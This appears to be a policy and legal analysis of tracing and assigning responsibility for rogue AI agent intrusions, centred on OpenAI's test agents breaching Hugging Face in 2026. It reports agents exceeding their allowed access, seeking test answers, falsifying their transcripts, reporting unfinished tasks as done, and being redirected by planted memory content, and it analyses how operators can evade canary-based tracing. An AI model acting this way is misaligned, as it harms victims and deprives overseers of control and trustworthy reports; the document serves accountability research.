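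A stolen credential rarely identifies the thief, but it can show that two investigations concern the same intruder. The evidence is stronger if few people could have obtained the credential. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where any other attacker could have found them too. If a key taken from inside a production system appears in both investigations, coincidence is a much less likely explanation.

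### How the Hugging Face intrusion led back to OpenAI

Two companies held the records that eventually connected Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI, and each was investigating what it thought was its own problem. OpenAI's problem involved ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, and Artifactory, an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages and which they also used to reach the internet.

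| Date (2026) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | | Responders discover an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory, take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 10 July | | An agent finds 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them with other agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 production workers and copy four private code repositories | |
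| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model drove it | |
| 17 July | | The company asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | | A new alert leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Responders find Hugging Face credentials in preserved files and contact Hugging Face |
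| 21 July | | The company publicly acknowledges its role |

Nine days passed between the start of the attack on 11 July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The discovery was partly luck. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from the Organization 1 account, found Hugging Face credentials among them, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this moment as the one when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. (His timeline, which he built from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report.)

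OpenAI's report says only that the matching credentials meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account, which strengthened the connection. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the files in that account when they found it, they might have had no credentials to call about.

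Both companies had clues to the agent's origin, so a lack of clues explains little of the delay. OpenAI's staff had connected strange network activity to ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and Hugging Face's records contained an OpenAI hostname. The stolen files were also a clue, at least in hindsight. The agents copied private files from CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity test problems, which would be an odd target for a criminal but might help a model pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Investigators who find an intruder looking for test answers should ask AI developers early about their experiments.

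The tracing also relied on OpenAI being willing to come forward. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged the intrusion within a day of making the connection, but another company could have replaced its own credentials and said nothing. Outsiders have confirmed only part of OpenAI's account. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but its scope did not include OpenAI's investigation or checking the claims in OpenAI's report. The account of how the evidence was pieced together therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

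The delay was much longer in the Medicare case. According to the dates given, an intruder entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates don't show who made the connection or from what evidence. But a delay that long can prevent tracing, because providers keep detailed logs for a limited time and the useful ones may be gone by then.

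### Asking the model providers

An investigator who has found an API key can ask the company that issued it whose account it belongs to. Often the investigator has only the agent's actions, with no key and no idea which company's model is behind them. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe the problem as one of divided records. The victim sees what the agent does but not its account, while the model provider sees the account and the requests but not what the agent does with the answers. The authors propose to connect the two with canaries, distinctive pieces of content that the agent reads and passes on to its model. The protocol has four steps:

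1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants canaries where the agent will read them. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it directly. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next, for example to the next machine in a range of addresses that the agent is scanning.
2. The authority notes when the agent read the content, perhaps from an alarm attached to a decoy file. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window around that moment to each participating provider.
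3. Each provider searches the requests that its customers made in that window and counts how many of the canaries appear in each session.
4. The provider ranks the sessions that reach a set threshold. It can warn or suspend the account itself, or give the candidates to the authority for further investigation.

In the hospital case, the authority could put a decoy server full of fake patient records on the network and wait for one of the 40 copies to open a file.

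The simplest canary is a random code in a file name or on a page. In the tests, a plain text search found every code that reached the model. Whether a code reached the model depended on where the authority put it, because agents often strip or summarise a page before their model sees it. Codes in visible text survived best. Even when another language model extracted the page's content first, the best-placed codes reached the agent's model more than 60 per cent of the time.

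An operator who expects canaries can destroy such codes by rewriting all incoming text. Against this, Chocron and colleagues use properties of meaning or style that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. A single property of this kind is too common to identify anyone, so the protocol relies on combinations. The authority draws *k* properties at random from a list of *n* and keeps the draw secret from the operator. A provider reports a session if at least *m* of the *k* appear in it. To escape, the operator's filter has to remove at least

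*k* − *m* + 1

of the chosen properties without knowing which they are. In the test on conversations, *n* was 30. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 3 there are 142,506 possible draws, and the filter must remove at least three of the five chosen properties. A filter that suppressed the same 15 properties in every message would escape half the time, and one that wanted to be certain of escaping would have to suppress 28.

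Chocron and colleagues tested this on synthetic conversations, real web pages, and an agent attempting 15 purpose-built hacking challenges. The table shows what share of marked sessions or pages the provider's search recovered when the authority planted five properties, and what share of unmarked ones it matched by mistake.

| Setting | Threshold | No evasion | Operator rewords everything | Operator targets the listed properties | False matches |
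|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewording alone did little to hide the agent except in conversations. An operator who knew the full list of planted properties did much better, escaping identification in about four out of five conversations. With nine planted properties instead of five, however, the provider recovered 84.7 per cent of conversations under the same targeted attack. Targeted rewriting also cut the share of challenges the agent solved by roughly half or more in separate runs of the hacking test with six or seven planted properties.

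The hacking results matter most here but have the weakest support. Nine of the 15 challenges were easy, the false-match rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, and the marked sessions may have been easier to detect because they were longer than the unmarked ones.

Even a low error rate would produce many false matches in a real search. At a strict setting for conversations (six of nine properties), the provider recovered 79 per cent of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.2 per cent of the rest. If a million sessions were active in the window, the search would return about 2,000 innocent candidates and probably the right one. The authority could repeat the exercise with a new draw and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors in the two searches are independent, about four innocent accounts would remain, and the right one would survive both searches about 62 per cent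 of the time. Random codes avoid this problem, so an authority that doesn't know whether the operator is hiding should plant both kinds of mark.

A cautious operator can also make the agent ignore anything that contains too many of the listed properties. In the tests, this meant discarding 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, 46 per cent of web pages and 43 per cent of hacking sessions. Chocron and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, as it would be for a scammer who needs to answer victims. An intruder that can attack thousands of poorly defended machines might accept losing nearly half of them.

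If the agent was using a stolen key, a match may lead to the company the key was stolen from. The match is still useful because the provider can look for earlier requests that show who wrote the agent's instructions. The search should also cover the provider's internal tests. OpenAI's agents were running in an internal evaluation in July, so a search limited to customer accounts would presumably have missed them.

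### Why self-hosted models defeat the search

The protocol works only if the agent reaches its model through a provider. It covers open-weight models when a company runs them for customers and logs each account's use. If the agent runs its own weights on a rented or captured machine, the canary still reaches the model, but no outside company has a record of it. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the protocol's scope and acknowledge that a malicious operator can evade it by using no hosted models. The exploit_agent system used both commercial and locally run models, so a search of providers' logs could have found only part of its activity.

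This gap is especially serious for unsponsored intrusions, because an agent with its own weights is best able to keep running after its operator has left. On a captured machine, investigators may still find the program that runs the model, the agent's instructions, and a record of where the weights came from. If the model was modified, the changes might narrow the search for whoever made them. An unaltered copy of a popular model would lead only to its developer, who has no reason to know who downloaded it or why.

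### Shared reporting of rogue agents

With a common register of incidents, companies could rely less on luck to compare notes. AI Central reports that in August 2026 more than 120 technology organisations proposed a shared mechanism for tracking and reporting rogue agent activity. It mentions the proposal in one sentence, without naming the organisations or a document, so the proposal should count as unconfirmed. The sentence does not suggest that a working system exists.

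The Hugging Face timeline suggests how much time a register could save. Hugging Face could have entered the hostname and the Organization 1 account soon after it found them. But OpenAI's responders didn't trace that account until after the alert of 19 July, and the two companies had made the connection by the following day, so a register that only compared what each side already knew would have saved a day at most. It would have saved more if it had sent Hugging Face's clues to AI developers and required them to search their systems, because OpenAI could then have started looking around 16 July or earlier. A canary planted during the attack might have done the same.

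A useful register would need to accept partial technical details from victims within hours and require developers to respond. It would also need to include smaller model hosts and cloud companies, since an agent can use any of them. Companies may hesitate to report their own agents if doing so exposes them to lawsuits, which is a matter for liability law.

### When investigators may write "no sponsor found"

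Investigators should finish by giving a separate confidence level for each claim, including whether the intruder was an agent, who launched it, and whether anyone was still directing it. In Operation Snowball, for example, the transcripts leave little doubt that a person was directing the agent, but they support only a tentative view of where that person came from and no view on whether a state was involved. Hugging Face correctly said on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, although it knew nothing about the operator at the time.

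A report that leaves the question of the sponsor open needs wording that reflects how hard anyone looked. A reasonable rule would let investigators write "no sponsor found" only when they have met all of the following conditions:

- They have explained why they think the intruder was an agent, and how confident they are.
- They have preserved the victim's logs and at least one set of the agent's own working files, and have checked each against the other.
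- They have followed model access, hosting, payment and credentials until each trail reached a responsible person or company, or a point where the records no longer exist or are out of reach.
- They have questioned every provider on those trails and the main AI developers, about internal tests as well as customers, and have listed those that refused or had deleted their logs.
- They have dated the finding and named the evidence that would reopen it.

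Until then, "sponsor not yet identified" is more accurate. Hugging Face was in this position on 16 July, when it had reconstructed the attack in detail but didn't know which company's model was behind it.

"No sponsor" is a much stronger claim, because it says that nobody was directing the agent. A failed search supports it only as far as the search would have found a sponsor who existed. Suppose investigators begin with a probability *s* that the agent has a hidden sponsor, and their methods would find such a sponsor with probability *d*. If they find nobody, and their methods never accuse the wrong party, the probability of a hidden sponsor becomes

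*s*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)].

If *s* is 90 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent, the probability that a sponsor exists is still 82 per cent after investigators fail to find one. If their methods would find 90 per cent of sponsors, it falls to 47 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but a high *s* is reasonable as long as every well-documented case has involved a laboratory or signs of a human operator. The value of *d* is probably low when the agent runs its own weights and investigators have only the victim's logs.

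Investigators would need positive evidence that people had stopped directing the agent before they could write "no sponsor". The best evidence would be a complete record of the instructions the agent received, showing a last human message followed by a long period in which the agent overcame serious obstacles alone. For an abandoned agent, this is easiest to establish if investigators find the person who launched it, because that person's accounts and devices can show when they last contacted it. The person's word is not enough, because a sponsor could falsely claim to have lost control. If the hospital's government has met the conditions above but has no such record, it can write only that it has found no sponsor as of the date of writing.

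## Deciding whether any company or state answers for it

Even if the hospital's investigators find no sponsor, someone can still be responsible for the intrusion without having directed it or known about it. Someone launched the agent and someone trained its model, and either could be a state. Each faces a different legal test, which depends mostly on what they did or knew before the agent reached the hospital.

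### The operator's intent

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. An operator who tells an agent to break into hospitals has the necessary intent at launch. If the police identified whoever wrote the "Skynet" instructions, a prosecutor could therefore bring charges even if that person had stopped watching the agent months earlier.

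Self-replication doesn't give such an operator much of a defence either. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that he meant to spread quietly. He misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it disabled thousands of computers. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required proof only that he intended the access. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 likewise does not require proof that the offender intended to enter any particular computer.

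The test fails when an agent with a lawful task breaks in on its own initiative. In *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, the former senior Justice Department official Kiran Raj calls it "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies behind the 2026 intrusions intended them. He thinks that even if an agent acts intentionally, prosecutors will struggle to attribute its intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, sees more room for a case against a company that tests its agents recklessly. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's offence of reckless damage applies only to someone who has intentionally gained unauthorised access, so it doesn't obviously cover a company that was reckless about whether its agent would break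 in.

British law has a similar gap. The basic offence requires intent to secure unauthorised access. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya questions whether the offence covers a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of causing harm.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case over the Hugging Face intrusion would succeed. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) summarises his view that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. American criminal law more often sets a lower bar, defining recklessness as consciously ignoring a substantial risk, which a company could do while thinking an intrusion fairly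 unlikely. Calo also said that proving that someone could have anticipated such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". Mishcon de Reya makes the same point about the next company in OpenAI's position.

Prosecutors would also have to choose to bring a case. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should spend its resources on people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish people who lawfully built something that a criminal then altered and spread. Neither remark clearly covers a company that builds a model lawfully and then loses control of it, as happened in most of the 2026 cases with a known operator. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. The FBI had announced no investigation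 when the Los Angeles Times published its report.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent. The hospital would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and fell short of that duty, and that this caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the operator to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner doesn't intend what the tiger does but knows that it could happen. (The comparison flatters the hospital's position, since common law usually holds a tiger's keeper liable even if the lock was good.)

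The operator of an abandoned agent might have been careless in giving it live credentials and no end date. But some operators may not realise they left anything running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. In one case, agents answered short conversational requests by setting up background processes with no end point, then reported that the job was done. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable owner would have checked whether anything was still running.

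The claim also weakens as the chain of events gets longer. If other people have modified the agent or given it new instructions since its launch, the operator will argue that those people caused the harm. The claim is weaker still if the agent replicates, because the copy that reached the hospital may be many steps removed from the one the operator started.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars this defence for everyone in the supply chain, including a company that adapts another company's model.

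AB 316 bars the defence that "the agent did it by itself" but creates no new liability. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. A company can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which a jury may find hard to distinguish from the barred defence. The law therefore matters most where the harm was foreseeable and the company would otherwise have tried to blame the agent. It doesn't help a hospital that has no one to sue, and it doesn't apply to criminal trials or disputes between states.

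### The developer

If the 40 machines hold an unaltered copy of a popular open-weight model, its developer may be the only party the hospital can identify. That makes the developer a tempting defendant, though it may have had little to do with the intrusion.

Shapira and colleagues describe two legal grounds for claims against developers. Under product liability, a court can hold a company responsible for harm from a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, it can make the company give up profits it earned unjustly at other people's expense. Both would be easiest to use against a company that sold the agent as a finished product.

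A developer is much harder to pursue over a model that was downloaded for free. It earned nothing directly from that copy, so a court may have no profit to take away. If the claim is about the model's design, the developer will argue that the model was safe when released, and that someone else removed its safeguards or supplied the program that turned it into an agent. Patel's remark about lawful creators suggests that federal investigators would be sympathetic. A plaintiff could reply that a developer who publishes weights knows that users will strip out the safeguards. The plaintiff would then have to show that a reasonable company would have withheld the model or built it differently.

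In the ARTEX thefts, victims whose keys were stolen were charged for the agents' requests, so model providers may have earned money from the intrusions. A victim could argue that a provider should return that money, but this would recover only the charges and would not pay for the damage to anyone's systems.

A developer's position is weakest when it is also the operator, as in the test intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models. The Los Angeles Times reports that Google has made a similar disclosure. A company testing its own model can't blame a stranger for modifying it, although it might blame a contractor that ran the test. Congress could still shield these companies from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption, which he opposed.

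### The state that launched the agent

Lack of intent is not a general defence for states. Under the International Law Commission's articles, intent matters only when the rule a state broke requires it, as the ban on genocide does. Violating another state's sovereignty requires no particular intent. The injured state must still connect the intrusion to the accused state, and the articles provide several ways to do so.

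| Article | What the injured state must show | When the connection fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4: State organs | An army, intelligence service or other part of the state used the agent | The user belonged to no state organ |
| 5: Delegated authority | The law empowered a company to do government work, and it used the agent in that role | The company was pursuing its own business |
| 7: Excess of authority | An official or empowered company exceeded its orders but acted in an official capacity | The person acted privately, with no appearance of state authority |
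| 8: Instructions or control | The state instructed a private group, or had effective control of the specific operation | The state gave only general support, such as money or malware |
| 11: Adoption | The state acknowledged the conduct and adopted it as its own | The state merely approved of it |

These rules cover an agent that is still doing what its sponsor wants, but it's less obvious that they cover one that a state has lost control of. Samuli Haataja, a lawyer at Griffith University in Australia, argues that they do in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). He says autonomy doesn't remove human control, because people exercise that control in advance when they program the software and set its goal. So if an agent sent to sabotage one country's uranium plant also damages a plant in another country, the state that sent it is responsible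 for both attacks, because the second also results from how people programmed the agent, even if they never foresaw it.

Part of this argument is less convincing now that agents run on large language models. Haataja reasons that software can't act contrary to its programming, and his main example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by following steps its makers had written. Nobody writes out a large language model's behaviour in that way. In July, OpenAI's agents pursued the goal they had been given, a high test score, but by means the company had tried to rule out.

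Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on that premise. She holds that a state can be responsible only for what human beings do or fail to do, so she looks for the human decision that contributed most to the harm. That decision is the operator's when someone closely controls the system. If the system runs by itself once activated, as some air defences do, the decisions that matter are whether to deploy it and within what limits. In intermediate cases, a person formally approves the system's recommendations but can't realistically check them, and responsibility may also rest on those who chose to adopt the system. A lost agent belongs in the same category as those air defences, so the decision that matters is the one officials made to release it, even if they later lost contact with it.

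In Boutin's last and most difficult scenario, future AI systems develop and behave beyond human control. She accepts that their link to any human conduct might then be too weak for attribution. A lawyer could instead treat the AI itself as the state's agent under Article 8, but Boutin considers this a poor solution because it implies that machines are independent agents. She still concludes that military AI creates no gap in state responsibility.

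That conclusion seems right for an agent that has only escaped or been left running, but it is less secure for one that a third party has redirected. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, someone other than the owner planted a link to an editable set of rules in an agent's memory, and the agent shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If a criminal did this to an intelligence service's lost agent and steered it into the hospital, the attack would look more like the criminal's than the service's, even though the service had supplied the agent. The service's connection to the attack might also be too weak to make it responsible if the intruder were a distant copy of its agent, running a different model under instructions that earlier copies had rewritten.

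A state might instead admit that the agent was its own and plead *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance materially impossible. Article 23 of the same articles rules out this plea if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state accepted the risk. A government that releases an autonomous hacking agent would have trouble showing that neither exception applies.

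States can also be at fault before anything goes wrong. Boutin argues that existing duties under humanitarian and human rights law already apply when a state designs, tests or buys military AI, and that wilful blindness about a supplier's product is no excuse. These duties would matter for automatic counterattack. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, warns that software which hacks back by itself would have to make complex legal and factual judgements, and that mistakes could escalate a conflict. A government could lose control of such software, which could attack a country that no one had decided to attack.

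If no state launched the agent, little of this applies. A state could still become responsible by adopting the intrusion, which requires more than praising it. International law experts give the example of a state using its own cyber forces to shield a private group's operation so that it can continue as the state's own. A host state that protected the hospital's intruder from removal so that it could keep attacking a rival might meet that standard. Otherwise, host states answer only for their own failures to act. The intrusion itself is then nobody's internationally wrongful act, and the hospital's government is left with whatever claims it has against private parties.

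### Whether someone is always responsible

Many lawyers and engineers think someone is always responsible for what an agent does, because someone has to train its model and someone, possibly the same company, has to connect that model to tools and start it. The law has long dealt with employees and officials who exceed their instructions, and it doesn't excuse an employer because the employee was unpredictable. Failing to contain something dangerous also counts as conduct, so a court can judge even an owner who did nothing. And if courts accepted that nobody is responsible once an agent is autonomous enough, companies would have a reason to build agents that way and to keep poor records of how they did it.

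The opposing view is based on fairness. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could know what it would do and had some control over it. A machine that keeps learning after its release behaves in ways its maker cannot predict, even in principle. Blaming the maker would then be unjust, but no one else deserves the blame more. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

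The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a related problem in 1996. When many people build a computer system, each contributes so little that none seems answerable for its failures. She argued that accountability is also lost when people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer or let software owners disclaim liability. Her work explains how this gap in accountability arises, but she thought society should resist it.

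Shapira and colleagues found the problem of many hands in a working system. An agent reset its owner's email account to protect a secret for someone other than its owner, but the secret could still be recovered. The blame could fall on the person who asked, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, or the company whose training had made it so compliant. The researchers say that agents can cause outcomes "for which no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility".

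The hospital case could easily turn out this way. Perhaps a company released an open model with reasonable safeguards, a hobbyist removed them, a volunteer published a tool for running agents, and a student used both for a class project and forgot to turn it off. A stranger's web page then gave the agent a new target. Some of these people were careless, but most broke no law. Making the student pay for the damage to a regional hospital network would be harsh, and a court that asked whether each of them could have foreseen the attack might find none of them liable.

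Both sides agree that people caused the hospital's intrusion. They dispute whether any of those people is at fault enough to bear the consequences, and the answer depends on what those consequences are. In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Abhimanyu George Jain argues that the gap in war crimes law is strictly one of culpability, meaning the guilty mind that a crime requires. He thinks that some prosecutions remain possible, and that where they don't, it is better to hold the warring state or group responsible. The same reasoning applies to the hospital. The fairness argument is strong against sending the student to prison but much weaker against making several careless parties share the bill, which courts in many countries can already do by dividing damages according to fault.

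Matthias is right that almost nobody would be responsible for what an agent does if people had to foresee its exact act, but negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Someone who gives a hacking agent a path to the internet can foresee that it may break into something, even if they can't guess the victim. After the incidents of 2026, the negligence standard should cover most escaped agents. It will work less well for abandoned and replicating agents built from free parts, where the harm may have been foreseeable in general but not by any particular person.

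### The false claim of lost control

Even after investigators trace an agent to its sponsor, the sponsor can claim to have lost control of it. This claim fits all the technical evidence, and it lets the sponsor present the attack as an accident and keep whatever the agent stole.

Falsely claiming to have lost control of an AI agent is most useful to a person or company facing prosecution, because hacking offences depend on intent. In civil cases, California's AB 316 stops defendants from using loss of control as a defence in itself, but the claim can still support an argument that the harm was unforeseeable.

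A state gets limited legal benefit from claiming that it lost control of an agent. If its own intelligence service launched the agent, then on Haataja's and Boutin's arguments the state is responsible either way. The claim mainly helps politically, because other governments may respond more mildly to an accident. Blaming a contractor would be a better legal excuse. Haataja recounts two examples from the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding guide by experts to international law in cyberspace. In the first, a company attacks a target on a state's orders and the malware spreads to a third country, and the state is responsible for that damage too. In the second, the company makes malware on the state's instructions but then uses it against a different country. The state isn't responsible for that attack because the company went beyond its instructions. A dishonest government therefore has more legal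 reason to claim that a contractor misused the agent, and investigators should examine that claim as carefully as a claim that the agent escaped control.

Several kinds of evidence can test the claim:

- **What the sponsor did when it noticed.** An operator that has really lost an agent normally tries to stop it and warn the victims. Records of revoked keys and emergency meetings from before anyone accused the sponsor are hard to explain away. A sponsor that kept paying for the agent's servers has a problem.
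- **The instructions.** If the targets or exclusions in the agent's original instructions match what it attacked, it didn't stray far.
- **The stolen data.** Someone who reads, sells or acts on the data after the supposed loss of control is benefiting from the intrusion and probably still has access to the agent's results.
- **Reruns.** Independent testers can run the same agent with the same instructions in a sealed copy of the environment and count how often it goes astray.

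Reruns need careful interpretation. If an agent strays in a share *p* of runs and the sponsor launched *n* of them, the chance that at least one strayed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent attacks a hospital in one of a thousand reruns, its sponsor's claim that the original attack was an accident looks absurd if the sponsor launched the agent only once. If the sponsor launched it a thousand times, the chance of at least one such accident was 63 per cent. Testers therefore need the launch records as well as the agent. They should also prefer logs that the agent couldn't alter, because OpenAI's agents worked out how to falsify their transcripts, and Shapira and colleagues repeatedly saw agents report success at tasks they hadn't completed.

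Some claims of lost control will be true but misleading. A sponsor could give an agent its targets, deliberately cut every connection to it, and then truthfully say that it can't call the agent back. This shouldn't relieve the sponsor of responsibility, because it had the intent that a hacking offence requires when it launched the agent. A state that planned the loss of control also can't treat it as an unforeseen event.

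The burden of proof matters because the sponsor holds most of the evidence. Normally the accuser has to prove the accusation, but international judges have eased that burden before. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not shift the burden of proof to Albania, but it let Britain rely on inference and circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the direct evidence.

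A sensible rule would first require the victim to prove that the accused party launched the agent or had someone launch it. If that party then claims it lost control, it should have to produce records of the agent's instructions, its launch and any attempts to shut it down. If it refuses, other governments can reasonably treat the agent as having acted on its orders. This rule couldn't apply in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, so prosecutors would need warrants to obtain these records and laws that require companies to keep them.

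This rule could hurt honest sponsors. An escaped agent may have deleted the logs that would clear its operator, and a government may refuse to reveal secret tools even when it is telling the truth. The rule could also discourage disclosure, because a company that expects others to presume the worst may say nothing. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it partly because OpenAI called. The presumption should therefore be weaker for a sponsor that comes forward before anyone has traced the agent to it and lets outsiders inspect its systems. If a company told the hospital's government that the agent was its own, the government should accept its help in shutting the agent down, ask for the records the same day, and make no promise about liability until it had read them.

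## Calling on the states whose machines the agent uses

Even if nobody admits to launching the agent, the hospital's government knows where the 40 machines are. Each of the three host states can order a hosting company to disconnect a machine, which the hospital's government can do only at home. It can base its request for such orders on the duty of due diligence, which concerns harm that others do from a state's territory.

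A host state can breach this duty without taking any part in the intrusion, because the breach is its own failure to act. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) makes this point and argues that omissions are far easier to attribute than governments seem to realise. If a host state's police ignored a warning about the agent, that failure is attributable to the state, no matter who launched the agent.

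### Where the duty comes from

The usual starting point is the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had done nothing to warn the ships. It said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The case is a close precedent for an unsponsored intrusion because the Court reached its decision without establishing who had laid the mines.

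In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts agreed on norms for how states should behave online. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" committed with information and communications technology. *Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the norm to the due diligence principle but describes it as voluntary. Two later UN groups reaffirmed the 2015 norms. According to UNIDIR (2026), one of them also recommended that states survey how they apply the norms.

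The Tallinn Manual treats due diligence as binding law. Under Rule 6 of its second edition, a state must exercise due diligence to stop anyone from using its territory for cyber operations that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences for it. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. *Due diligence*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, notes that the manual's experts agreed unanimously that this general duty extends to cyberspace. They didn't think it included a duty to prevent operations in advance.

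### Which governments accept it as binding

CCDCOE has collected official positions that 24 states and the African Union published between 2019 and 2024, and also cites a statement by Finland.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | Governments |
|---|---|
| A binding duty | Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland; also the African Union |
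| A voluntary norm, or not yet established as law | Canada, Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Unclear | China, Poland, Singapore |

Some of these governments do not make clear whether they accept a legal duty. Australia says in its statement only that a state "should" take reasonable steps, although CCDCOE counts Australia among the states that accept a duty. China says that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory to be used for activities that undermine national security or interests, but does not say whether this is already law. Singapore wants governments to clarify the whole subject first.

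Britain argues against a binding duty because states have called the norm non-binding, which suggests that they don't yet behave as if the law required it. Canada hasn't accepted a binding duty either, but it rejects this inference because a legal rule can exist alongside a voluntary norm. Israel argues that response teams in different countries already exchange information and help each other voluntarily, not because they feel legally obliged.

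The American position is less negative than its place in the table suggests. The United States says it hasn't identified the state practice that would support a general duty, but it adds that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. The basis for this "must" is unclear if there is no general duty, but a government whose hospital is offline can still quote the statement when asking another state for help.

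Scholars disagree as well. Kenny (2023), in *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations in International Law*, argues that due diligence obligations belong to specific rules and that due diligence in general creates no binding duties. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, dispute the assumption that states have no duty to be diligent in cyberspace unless they have agreed to a special rule for it. They find a patchwork of existing duties to protect others that also apply online. If they are right, the hospital's government should look for several specific duties that fit its case rather than rely on one broad principle.

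A host state that ignores a well-founded request commits an internationally wrongful act of its own if the duty is binding. The injured state can then demand reparation and may have stronger responses available. If the norm is voluntary, ignoring the request is unfriendly but lawful.

### Whether it covers an agent that no state directs

Norm 13(c), read literally, does not help the hospital's government. The norm covers internationally wrongful acts, which must be attributable to a state. An agent that no state directs can't commit one on this reading, so a host state that knowingly left the agent running would not contravene the norm.

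The same reading would exclude ordinary criminals, and few governments seem to want that. Another paragraph of the 2015 report urges states to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory "to commit such acts", which would be odd wording if private groups could never commit them. But the sentence could refer only to proxies, private groups whose acts are attributable to the state that uses them. The text alone doesn't show which reading is correct.

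The Tallinn rule avoids the problem because it depends on what happens to the victim. CCDCOE notes that private people generally can't violate international law, but that their operations still fall under the duty if they have serious adverse consequences. The operation must also affect a right of the victim state, which is hard to apply if only states can violate such rights. A workable test is whether the intrusion would have violated the victim's rights if a state had carried it out. Disabling a hospital network from abroad would very probably meet that test.

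Governments have described the activity that triggers the duty in quite different words.

| Government | What the host has to act against | An undirected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Harmful acts, "irrespective of the author or source" | Covered |
| Netherlands | Activity that violates another state's right, by people on the territory or through networks there | Covered |
| United States | Harmful activity of which another party has notified the host | Covered, though perhaps not by law |
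| Japan | Operations that include those "not attributable to any State" | Probably covered |
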